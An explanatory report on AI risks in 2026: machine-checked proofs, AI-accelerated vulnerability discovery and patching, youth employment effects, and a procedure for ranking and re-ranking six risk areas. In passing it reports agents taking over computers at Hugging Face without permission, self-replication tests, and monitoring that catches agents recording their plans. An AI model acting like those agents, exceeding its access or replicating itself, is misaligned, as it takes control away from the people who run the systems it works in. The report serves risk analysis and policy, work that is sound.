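Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI can write difficult proofs, but not every proof a company announces is machine-checked. Kontorovich reports that about half of the AI systems that claimed gold-medal scores at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad used formal methods. The rest wrote in ordinary language, and people had to judge their answers. Whether the proofs were machine-checked is also a question for the groundbreaking results that OpenAI attributes to its 2026 models, because a model can solve an open problem without Lean having accepted the proof.

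A proof that Lean accepts still needs two checks. Someone has to check for unproved steps, which an author can leave in with the placeholder "sorry". Lean's list of the assumptions a theorem uses shows any such gap. Someone also has to read the formal statement and confirm that it expresses the intended theorem. Kontorovich says he would gladly rely on an AI that produced ten formally verified papers a year, provided he could read the statements himself.

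He also says that in September 2025 he couldn't even state most of the theorems he cared about in Lean, because its library lacked the necessary definitions. Similarly, before anyone can prove that a web server is secure, somebody has to describe the network, the operating system and the attacker in a form that the proof assistant can use.

### How faster discovery can widen the attacker's window

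Attackers can still gain if AI speeds up the discovery of flaws equally for both sides. Suppose, without the speedup, defenders would find a flaw after 300 days of searching and attackers after 400. Writing the fix and installing it everywhere takes another 90 days. Defenders would then finish on day 390, ten days before attackers find the flaw.

Now AI makes both searches ten times as fast, while fixing and installing still take 90 days. Defenders find the flaw on day 30 and finish on day 120. Attackers find it on day 40, so they have 80 days to use it. In general,

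attacker's window = repair time − (defenders' lead in discovery ÷ speed-up)

A result below zero means defenders finish in time. Here the repair time is 90 days and the lead is 100. The tenfold speed-up cuts that lead to ten days, so defenders would have to make and install the repair in that time to close the window.

Publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw, because attackers can compare the old code with the new. If the comparison takes 10 days and some users take 60 days to install the fix, those users are exposed for up to 50 days. If AI cuts the comparison to one day, they are exposed for up to 59.

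A flaw in PHP, the language behind an estimated 70% of websites, shows how long repair can take. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026), the PHP Foundation had known about the underlying problem since 2024 but had not found a way to exploit or fix it. Researchers at the security firm Calif began an audit with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026 and found an exploit on 11 August. The fix came out 71 days later, a day ahead of schedule because details had leaked.

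OpenAI's researchers identified the first of the two flaws on the same day as Calif, and the security firm Wiz discovered both independently, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. The overlap supports the idea that defenders fix what attackers would soon have found. But Tom's Hardware raises the possibility that nobody could have exploited the flaws without AI. PHP 8.1 and older versions will get no official fix, so websites that stay on them will remain exposed.

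OpenAI calls the period before attackers get equally good models the "Defender's Window". AISI found that open models matched leading closed ones after about four to seven months. The PHP work took 83 days from the start of the audit to the fix. If defenders had started on the day the model came out, they would have had five weeks to four months left to install the fix before an equally good open model appeared. Attackers with access to a closed model wouldn't have to wait for an open one.

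### The long run and the transition

Anthropic expects defenders to win in the end. Defenders can search their own code before releasing it, while attackers usually have to wait until it is in use. One fix can protect millions of computers. Developers can also remove memory errors by switching programming languages, and they can use proofs for the parts that matter most, such as certificate checks.

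This outcome depends on how many flaws new code contains. Suppose developers remove 90% of a program's flaws each year and add 100 new ones, so the total settles at about 111. If AI helps them write eight times as much code with as many flaws per line, the total settles at about 889. Unless new code also becomes cleaner, the growth in software will cancel much of the gain from better scanning.

The same company warns that the period before then is risky, because people are finding flaws faster than they are fixing them. A list of thousands of known but unfixed flaws is also a tempting target, since anyone who stole it would learn of the flaws without having to search for them.

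For large, well-funded software makers, the defensive gains may already offset much of the growth in AI's hacking skill. Mozilla's 271 fixes suggest this, though no one has measured whether attacks on Firefox became less successful. Small organisations that run old software have gained much less. The sharp rise in AI-driven attacks on British organisations since September shows that defence had not caught up overall by late 2026.

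Safer code should also make it harder for AI agents to take over computers without permission, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Safer code does almost nothing against biological misuse or persuasion, so it gives no reason to lower the growth estimates for those threats.

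## Measuring job effects in software and quantitative work

AI can also cause harm without an attacker or a misbehaving agent, if employers use it for work they would otherwise have paid people to do. Programmers, analysts and other mathematically trained staff may lose work first, because models have improved fastest at code and mathematics. Employers are hiring fewer young people in occupations where AI is useful, but this decline extends well beyond software, and economists disagree about how much of it AI caused.

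### From model skill to jobs

A model's skill affects employment through several steps. The model has to be able to help with an occupation's tasks, which economists call exposure. Employers have to adopt it, it has to make their staff more productive, and the employers then have to decide they need fewer people.

Each step between a model's ability to do a task and the loss of jobs can fail. A model might be very good at matching a firm's invoices to its payments, because it is easy to check whether the totals agree. The firm might still not buy it, or its accounts clerks might spend the hours they save checking the model's work. If the model does save time overall, the firm might use that time to take on more customers and need just as many clerks.

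People often skip these steps and treat exposure as a forecast of job loss. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that a highly exposed job won't necessarily face lower demand. Exposed work isn't always checkable, either. Recent measures rate artistic jobs as more exposed than physical ones, and data on how people use Anthropic's models suggest high exposure in teaching and coaching. So job losses in exposed occupations wouldn't prove that checkable work is disappearing first.

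Software probably adopted AI earlier than most industries. In September 2023, only 3.7% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*. By 2026, over 70% of software developers reported using it every day, according to a survey cited in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). The two figures come from different years and count different things, so they are not directly comparable.

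The last step depends on how much more customers buy:

staff needed = total output ÷ output per person

If AI makes each programmer 30% more productive and customers buy 10% more software, a company needs about 15% fewer programmers. If customers buy 50% more software, it needs about 15% more programmers.

### The 19% gap

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence on employment. It uses records from the American payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compares employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

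Among workers aged 22–25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The 19% gap among young workers came from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs, and total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count of more than 100,000 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first half of 2026, but that is less than 0.1% of American jobs, and a company may prefer blaming AI to admitting that sales are poor.

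Some of the payroll results fit the idea that checkable work is automated first. Employment of young workers fell most where people delegate tasks to AI rather than use it as an aid, and tasks are easier to delegate when the results are easy to check. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking over the "checkable, process-intensive tasks" that used to justify hiring juniors.

However, leaving out computer occupations barely changes their estimate. If the gap came mainly from models' skill at code, leaving out those occupations should have shrunk it. A program can't easily tell a good customer service answer from a bad one, but customer service is among the exposed occupations where young workers have lost ground while older workers' employment held steady or grew, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

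Job losses in software may be concentrated among programmers. IntuitionLabs (2026), a vendor relaying figures from IEEE Spectrum, reports that employment of programmers fell by 27.5% between 2023 and 2025, while employment of software developers, who do more design, fell by 0.3%. We would expect this if AI affects checkable work most, since programmers often write code to somebody else's specification and the code can be checked against it. But the figures are weak evidence, because they are second-hand and employers may also have stopped using the title "programmer".

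The evidence on quantitative work is thinner still. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formally taught knowledge, such as mathematics and data analysis. The pattern was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for how many workers in each occupation had degrees. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) measures exposure by college major, a more direct way to study mathematics graduates.

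### Remote work and other explanations

The jobs most exposed to AI are also mostly jobs that people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two measures, where 1 would mean that both rank occupations in exactly the same order. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025.

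Lambert and Schindler found that AI exposure and remote work, when analysed separately, each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires going to juniors (comparing occupations two standard deviations apart). When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero. Remote work could plausibly have this effect because juniors are harder to supervise from a distance and learn less from colleagues they rarely meet.

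The timing is also evidence against AI as the original cause. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. Federal Reserve researchers estimate that remote work could explain up to 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic, according to Fortune (2026).

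Brynjolfsson and colleagues dispute this explanation for their own data. They estimate that young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Accounting for remote work lowers that estimate only to 15 points. They also find a gap in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The two teams measure different things, and the junior share of new hires can fall even if the number of young people employed does not.

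Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the 18 points to 9. This correction could remove an unrelated cause, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or part of AI's real effect, because models are good at what colleges teach.

The ADP figures may also overstate the national gap between the most and least exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, that gap was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The ADP clients in the sample are larger than typical American firms. However, the survey comparison ends in 2024, and the payroll gap has kept growing since.

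Unemployment figures show no sudden collapse in employment. In March 2026, 5.6% of recent graduates were unemployed, compared with 3.1% of graduates of all ages. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees, although those without are much less exposed to AI. It concludes that AI is probably not driving the weakness in the job market. But a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and works in a café counts as employed. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), 42% of recent graduates were underemployed in the second quarter of 2026, meaning they had jobs that don't usually require a degree.

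AI probably explains little of the fall in 2022, when few firms used it, and more of the widening since 2025. Nobody has convincingly separated its effect from other causes. A study that followed similar firms before and after they adopted AI would help, though firms that adopt early may differ in other ways.

### More code than finished software

Studies of programmers' output show why big gains in a checkable skill need not lead to big cuts in staff. One study followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. It measured output in pull requests, proposed changes to shared code that colleagues review before accepting.

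At the company He and colleagues studied, the average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. This figure covers the 564 developers with at least three active months and includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. The study's main estimate of AI's effect is a 1.46-fold increase. Two methods that compare developers only with colleagues who hadn't yet adopted AI gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither of them statistically firm. The company put no limit on spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

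The extra code doubled the load on each reviewer, and the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. Automatic reviewers took over much of the work. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is reassuring, but this measure would miss problems that take years to appear.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub from 2022 to 2026. They compared developers who had adopted AI with similar developers from a year earlier. The table gives output with all three generations of AI coding tools as a multiple of output without them.

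| Stage of the work | Output with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage because people still have to decide what to build, review it and release it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with equal weights, shows how strict this limit is:

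output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Code and human effort both start at 1. Raising code alone to 2.8 raises output to only 1.24, and even unlimited code would raise it to only 1.26. If code rises to 2.8 and human effort doubles, output reaches 2.27. The people who do the remaining steps therefore become more valuable, and a company that wants more software has a reason to hire them.

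Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the three months after release. The apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

### Work that programs can't easily grade

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on a wider range of work. It contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it.

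The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI score, measured as the share of projects completed successfully, rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months, or from 6 projects to 38. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set the higher score in mid-2026, so newer models may do better. It still failed about five projects in six, but the best score doubled roughly every three months, as fast as time horizons on software tasks have grown.

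This increase is some evidence against the view that AI improves slowly at work that can't be checked automatically. But part of it came from better supporting software and a larger budget, and some of the projects involve code. A score that starts near zero can also multiply several times while AI still can't do most of the work.

The index shows how hard such work is to grade automatically. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. The picture it delivered looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open the design file to notice the flaw. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that matched human verdicts on older AI models overall, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.25%.

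Results on occupational tests depend heavily on how well the test defines each task. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite OpenAI's GDPval, a 2025 benchmark of economically valuable tasks on which AI matched or beat professionals nearly half the time. But the best score on the Remote Labor Index that year was 2.5%.

### Losing the jobs that train experts

Job losses confined to a few occupations are easier to cushion than widespread ones. A government can identify the people affected and subsidise their retraining, and other occupations are still hiring. In the ADP data, growth in jobs less exposed to AI offset most of the jobs young workers lost in exposed ones. If AI became good at most office work at once, displaced workers would have fewer occupations to move into.

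But a narrow shock can do lasting damage if it removes the jobs where people become experts. In Lambert and Schindler's model, a junior employee's value to a firm is what she produces now, minus her wage and the time spent supervising her, plus the chance that she becomes a valuable senior. If AI does the simple work more cheaply, her current output is worth less. She may also leave once trained, so each firm has a reason to leave the training to others.

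When a company hires fewer junior programmers, the effect on its supply of expert reviewers takes years to appear. Suppose a company hires 20 junior programmers a year and one in four becomes an expert reviewer after eight years. Cutting the intake to 16 saves money immediately, but from the ninth year it reduces the supply of new reviewers from five a year to four. By then the company may have much more AI-written code to review. AI systems might be able to do the reviewing, but if the company relies on this and is wrong, it can't train experienced reviewers quickly.

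Employers are still hiring juniors. Entry-level jobs made up 38.6% of ZipRecruiter postings in March 2026, down from 43.4% three years earlier, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026). At the company He and colleagues studied, AI raised junior and senior engineers' output by broadly similar amounts, so juniors who use AI may still be worth hiring.

The right response depends on the cause. Lambert and Schindler think firms can overcome the problems of remote work with better management, and cite a study in which one day a month in the office raised productivity. They expect governments would need more drastic measures if AI turned out to be the main cause of the decline.

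## Ranking the risks and deciding when to re-rank

A government with a limited budget for AI risk has to decide how much to spend on young people who can't find work, on hacking and on a small chance of a pandemic. It could compare the six areas in these steps:

1. Estimate how much harm AI adds in each area now, as an expected amount per year.
2. Estimate how fast that harm is growing.
3. Describe the worst plausible outcome.
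4. Grade the evidence behind each estimate.
5. Subtract the harm that defenders will prevent.
6. Ask where further effort would prevent the most harm.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the international standard ISO 31000, under which organisations weight each risk's impact by its likelihood and spend in proportion to the result. But the same money can prevent more harm when spent on a smaller risk. Suppose phishing costs a country $1 billion a year, and $10 million of staff training would cut that by 1%, saving $10 million. Attacks on water companies have an expected cost of $200 million a year, and the same $10 million would cut that by 20%, saving $40 million. The proportional rule would give phishing five times as much money, although the first $10 million saves four times as much at the water companies.

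Defence can slow the growth of a harm as well as reduce its current level. If attackers' progress alone would double a harm every five months and defenders' progress alone would halve it every ten, the harm doubles every ten months, because in that time attackers multiply it by four and defenders divide it by two.

### Why growth alone is a poor guide

A harm that costs one dollar a year and doubles every month will still cost only about $4,000 a year after 12 months. Growth figures also usually describe what models can do, which may rise much faster than the damage. These figures are most reliable for skills that a program can grade.

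Fast growth matters if it lasts long enough. Suppose a fast-growing risk now causes $10 million of harm a year and doubles every 5 months, while a slow-growing one causes $100 million and doubles every 15 months. They are equal after t months, when

10 × 2^(t/5) = 100 × 2^(t/15)

t = log₂(10) ÷ (1/5 − 1/15) ≈ 25

Both risks then cause about $316 million of harm a year. A year later, the fast one causes about $1.7 billion and the slow one about $550 million. The slow risk's total damage remains higher until about month 34, so it should rank first for somebody planning two years ahead, while the fast risk should rank first over five years if its growth continues. The fast risk has to double five times to catch up in annual harm, and few trends in this field have been steady for that long.

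The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. In the table, the doubling times of 5 and 15 months are for ability, and harm grows at the same rate as ability unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Change to the example | Fast risk overtakes after |
|---|---|
| None | 25 months |
| Faster AI research speeds up both risks 1.7-fold | 15 months |
| Harm grows with the square root of ability in both | 50 months |
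| Harm grows with the square root of ability in the fast risk only | 100 months |
| Harm grows with the cube root of ability in the fast risk only | Never |
| The slow risk counts ten times as much because of its severe worst case | 50 months |
| The fast risk counts three times as much because of its severe worst case | 13 months |

With a square root, ability has to quadruple before harm doubles, so harm takes twice as long to double as ability does. For some kinds of work, even a cube root may overstate the growth. On GitHub, AI multiplied the lines of code that developers wrote by 17.3, which has a cube root of about 2.6, but it multiplied software releases by only 1.3. Harm can also grow faster than ability for a while, as when a model masters the last step that was holding back an attack.

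### Filling in the six areas

The next table gives rough ranges and grades the evidence for each entry. "Good" means a direct measurement with plenty of data, "fair" means an indirect measurement of the harm, and "poor" means a disputed or very indirect measurement. "Judgement" means no measurement exists, so the entry is an informed guess.

| Area | Harm AI adds now | Growth | Worst plausible case | Effect of defence |
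|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | $3–30 billion a year (judgement) | Task length doubled every 4–8 months up to early 2026 (good) | Hundreds of billions of dollars and thousands of deaths (judgement) | Large for big software makers, small elsewhere (fair) |
| AI research automation | None directly (judgement) | AI has raised Anthropic's pace 1.2 to 2.4 times (poor) | Brings the other worst cases forward (judgement) | Almost none (judgement) |
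| Biological and chemical misuse | 10–1,000 expected deaths a year (judgement) | By mid-2025, AI had multiplied beginners' success at a typical laboratory task by 0.7 to 2.6 (fair) | Millions of deaths (judgement) | Some, mainly from DNA screening (judgement) |
| Persuasion | 0–0.1% of votes in a targeted election, plus unknown losses to fraud (poor) | 0–3.5 points of opinion per model update (fair) | A chatbot's owner entrenches a government (judgement) | Small, though most people ignore the messages (fair) |
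| Taking control from humans | Up to a few million dollars from runaway agents, plus an unknown chance of disaster (judgement) | Self-replication tests: 5% to 60% success in about two years (fair); strategy: unknown | Permanent loss of control (judgement) | Monitoring catches agents that write down their plans (fair) |
| Jobs | 0–19% fewer young workers in exposed occupations (poor) | The gap grew from 15% to 19% in 11 months (good), but AI's share of it is unclear | Years of lost income for tens of millions of people (judgement) | Hiring in other occupations has offset most losses (fair) |

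The whole procedure starts from the column on current harm, which is mostly judgement. For cyber offence, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* cites an estimate that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The range in the table is based on a figure of $300 billion and the assumption that AI adds between 1% and 10%. The biological range is based on the assumption that AI adds between one in a million and one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people. Reasonable people could choose numbers ten times higher or lower.

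UK AISI measured how much models' ability to copy themselves to other computers (self-replication) rose between 2023 and 2025. At the time, it had no evidence of models trying to do this without instructions.

AI research automation needs to be treated separately from the other risks to avoid counting the same harm twice. If automating AI research speeds up hacking, the extra damage is already counted in the row for cyber offence. Work that slows or steers research automation should get credit for the harm it prevents in all the other rows.

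### Two defensible rankings

A finance minister who wants to know which bills will grow first could reasonably rank the areas very differently from a civil defence planner worried about disasters.

| Position | By growth in harm to the end of 2027 | By worst-case severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cyber offence | Taking control from humans |
| 2 | AI research automation | Biological and chemical misuse |
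| 3 | Taking control from humans | AI research automation |
| 4 | Jobs | Cyber offence |
| 5 | Persuasion | Persuasion |
| 6 | Biological and chemical misuse | Jobs |

Both rankings are judgements. Taking control ranks third for near-term growth because companies are giving agents more access, and some agents have already broken into real systems. Biological misuse ranks last for near-term growth because laboratory work is slow to learn, though a trial with newer models could change that ranking. Job losses rank last for severity because governments can support people who lose work but can't reverse the deaths a pandemic causes.

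The rankings differ mainly in how much weight they give to a small chance of enormous harm. A planner who thinks that permanently losing control of AI would also wrong every later generation will rank that risk first even if it is very unlikely. Another planner may refuse to set the budget based on the least certain estimates.

The exchange rate between money and lives matters just as much, and people who write risk policies often set one without discussing it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That treats one death or grave injury as roughly equal to $100 million. Saeri and colleagues told the experts they surveyed that an outcome was catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, which works out at $100,000 a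 death.

Neither was meant as a price for a life, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the points on their scale may not be equivalent. But at $100,000 a death, even 1,000 expected deaths a year from biological misuse come to $100 million, far less than any figure in the range for cyber offence. At $100 million a death, they come to $100 billion, more than three times the top of that range.

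AI research automation is near the top of both lists, so it is worth watching however these questions are settled. The next million dollars may still be better spent elsewhere. A law requiring every DNA supplier to screen its orders would close a known gap, and helping small organisations install security fixes faster would counter attacks that are already happening. Retraining programmes are a less promising use of the money until someone establishes how much of the fall in junior hiring AI caused. These are judgements too, since nobody has published comparable figures for harm prevented per dollar across the six areas.

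### What OpenAI tracks

OpenAI's priorities are closer to the severity ranking. Its framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The company promises to have suitable safeguards before releasing a model that reaches the High threshold in any of these categories. A Critical rating also requires safeguards during development.

To qualify for tracking, a capability must meet five criteria:

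- There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure the capability.
- The harm would meet the company's definition of severe.
- People could not have caused it in the same way, or at the same scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or there would be no feasible way to remedy it.

The second criterion favours skills that are easy to test. OpenAI lists long-range autonomy and self-replication, which both matter for taking control from humans, only as "research categories" because it considered its account of how they would cause harm too immature. This is sensible for a policy that ties duties to test results, but using the same criterion to rank risks would push the dangers that are hardest to measure toward the bottom.

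Job losses would probably fail the last criterion, since they build up slowly and governments can respond.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025. The framework says that persuasion didn't fit the criteria, which focus on OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company would instead rely on its rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

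The decision was reasonable given the evidence about election campaigns, where AI still reaches few voters. It looks less reasonable for popular chatbots, which already have an audience. The decision also came more than a year before experiments showed AI beating champion debaters. A company can decide that a risk is too small for special safeguards and still measure it, which would at least show when to reconsider the decision.

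In May 2026, OpenAI brought persuasion back in a different document, its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which covers "harmful manipulation" alongside cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The company wrote the framework to explain how its practices meet new rules in California and the European Union, so regulation was probably a bigger reason than new evidence for the category's return.

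The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the 2025 version's thresholds, especially for cyber. It also says that only the cyber category triggered safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. A High rating for AI self-improvement required only better security. If that reading is right, a model that excelled at research but wasn't rated High for cyber could have worked inside OpenAI without those safeguards, even though a misaligned model might do the most lasting damage in AI research.

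Events forced OpenAI to revise its Preparedness Framework in 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company said that the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity had added urgency. OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, much of which dates back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

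OpenAI staff noticed some of the agents' unapproved activity in late May. If the company had decided beforehand to review its priorities whenever it saw such activity, the review could have started almost three months before the August announcement.

### What experts and risk models add

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) doesn't rank risks. Its 2026 edition has chapters on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, loss of control and the labour market. It covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI ability, so it leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered. It has no risk chapter on the automation of AI research, which the summary mentions as a reason progress might accelerate before 2030.

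This broader list makes sense for governments, which have to deal with unemployment as well as dangerous models. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can lock in policies that don't work and waiting for proof can leave people unprotected. The dilemma is most serious for biological misuse and loss of control, where the proof might be a disaster.

The survey by Saeri and colleagues is the best source for an explicit ranking by experts. In late 2025 they asked 272 AI experts to assess 24 risks over three rounds. The experts saw one another's anonymous reasoning between rounds and could revise their answers. The table gives the experts' average estimates of the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 for four of the five risks they considered most severe. "Practical measures" means that companies and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce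 the risk.

| Risk | With existing practices | With practical measures | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The estimates that assume practical measures are relevant to the last step of the procedure, because they suggest that the experts saw the race between developers as unusually open to improvement. But Saeri and colleagues described the measures only briefly, so different experts may have imagined different policies, and nobody estimated what the measures would cost.

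The survey results can't show which of the two rankings above is right. The survey puts cyberattacks in the same category as biological weapons. The five most severe risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, too close to rank meaningfully. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, even the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists. The experts also answered before the acceleration of 2026.

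The percentages look high partly because a loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe. Cybercrime may already cost more than that each year, so an expert who added up many small attacks could have thought the threshold easy to reach. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasters in tournaments put the chances of far worse outcomes, such as 800 million deaths, at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Still, the experts gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of catastrophe even with practical measures, which suggests that OpenAI's three tracked categories leave out harms that many specialists take seriously.

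Quantitative models could help locate these disagreements. SaferAI modeled nine kinds of cyberattack and found that the AI systems available in 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of them. More attackers, more attempts, higher success rates and greater damage all contributed to the increase, and no single factor dominated. Because all nine models measure economic damage from cyberattacks, they can't show whether cyber deserves more money than biology. Nine human experts made estimates for one scenario, and they differed much more on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than on the chance of success. SaferAI advises against using its exact figures for decisions at this stage, so the models are most useful for finding where experts disagree.

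### Signals that should force a re-ranking

New evidence can change a ranking quickly, and people who have built a programme around the old ranking may be slow to admit it. They can reduce this problem by choosing thresholds for re-ranking in advance. The thresholds below are judgements, and "latest reading" means the most recent result in each area.

| Signal | Latest reading | Threshold | What should change |
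|---|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code sample | About 0.76 | Below 0.70, along with better recall of obscure facts outside software | Raise biological misuse, persuasion and taking control |
| Success on judgement tasks | METR staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful | Experts who don't know who wrote each design would use AI's at least half as often as people's | Raise AI research automation and taking control |
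| Laboratory trial with beginners | AI multiplied success on the whole sequence by an estimated 1.32 (mid-2025 models) | At least an 80% chance that AI raises success by half or more | Raise biological misuse |
| Working rewards for soft skills | Choosing replies with a reward model added 0.6 to 2.3 points of opinion | Training adds 5 points with real people, and the gain is still measurable a month later | Raise persuasion and taking control |
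| Faster patching | About 3 fixes a day for every 21 flaws Anthropic reports | Fixes outnumber new reports for six months | Lower cyber offence |

At the 2026 rate of improvement, log-perplexity could fall below 0.70 by spring 2027. The threshold also includes factual recall because the test text is all code. If log-perplexity falls without any gain in recall, the estimates for cyber offence and AI research should rise, but there would be little reason to change the biology estimate.

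The laboratory threshold is deliberately looser than the usual scientific standard. The 2025 trial was too small to reliably detect even a doubling in the odds of success, so a rule that required statistical significance could miss a serious change. The trial doesn't meet the looser threshold either, since its best estimate is below 1.5.

Patching is the only signal in the table that would lower a risk, and the number of flaws defenders find would be a poor measure of it. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's model helped build working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, including 588 previously unknown flaws. OpenAI also sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. These figures don't show how many flaws the maintainers have fixed.

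Faster AI research should prompt a review of every row at once. OpenAI's framework sets the Critical level for self-improvement at a generation of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. That threshold is too late for re-ranking, because the 25-month crossover would shrink to about 12 months if AI only doubled the pace of progress everywhere. A twofold speed-up would be a better trigger, and METR's central estimates for Anthropic already imply a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

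Reviews also need fixed dates, in case something important happens that nobody chose to measure. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes combining automatic triggers with a review every three or six months, though he hasn't tested the scheme. A risk that doubles every five months grows about 1.5-fold in three months, 2.3-fold in six and 5.3-fold in a year, so annual reviews would be too slow for cyber offence.

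The signals will go out of date. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends that policymakers be able to replace a metric as well as update its threshold. A metric would need replacing if, for example, OpenAI changed its tokenizer or developers began training on the judgement tasks.

False alarms are likely too. If each of the five signals in the table had a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given quarter, and the false alarms were independent, about 41% of quarters would have at least one. When a signal crosses its threshold, people should therefore re-estimate the affected rows within weeks and move money only if the new estimates support it.
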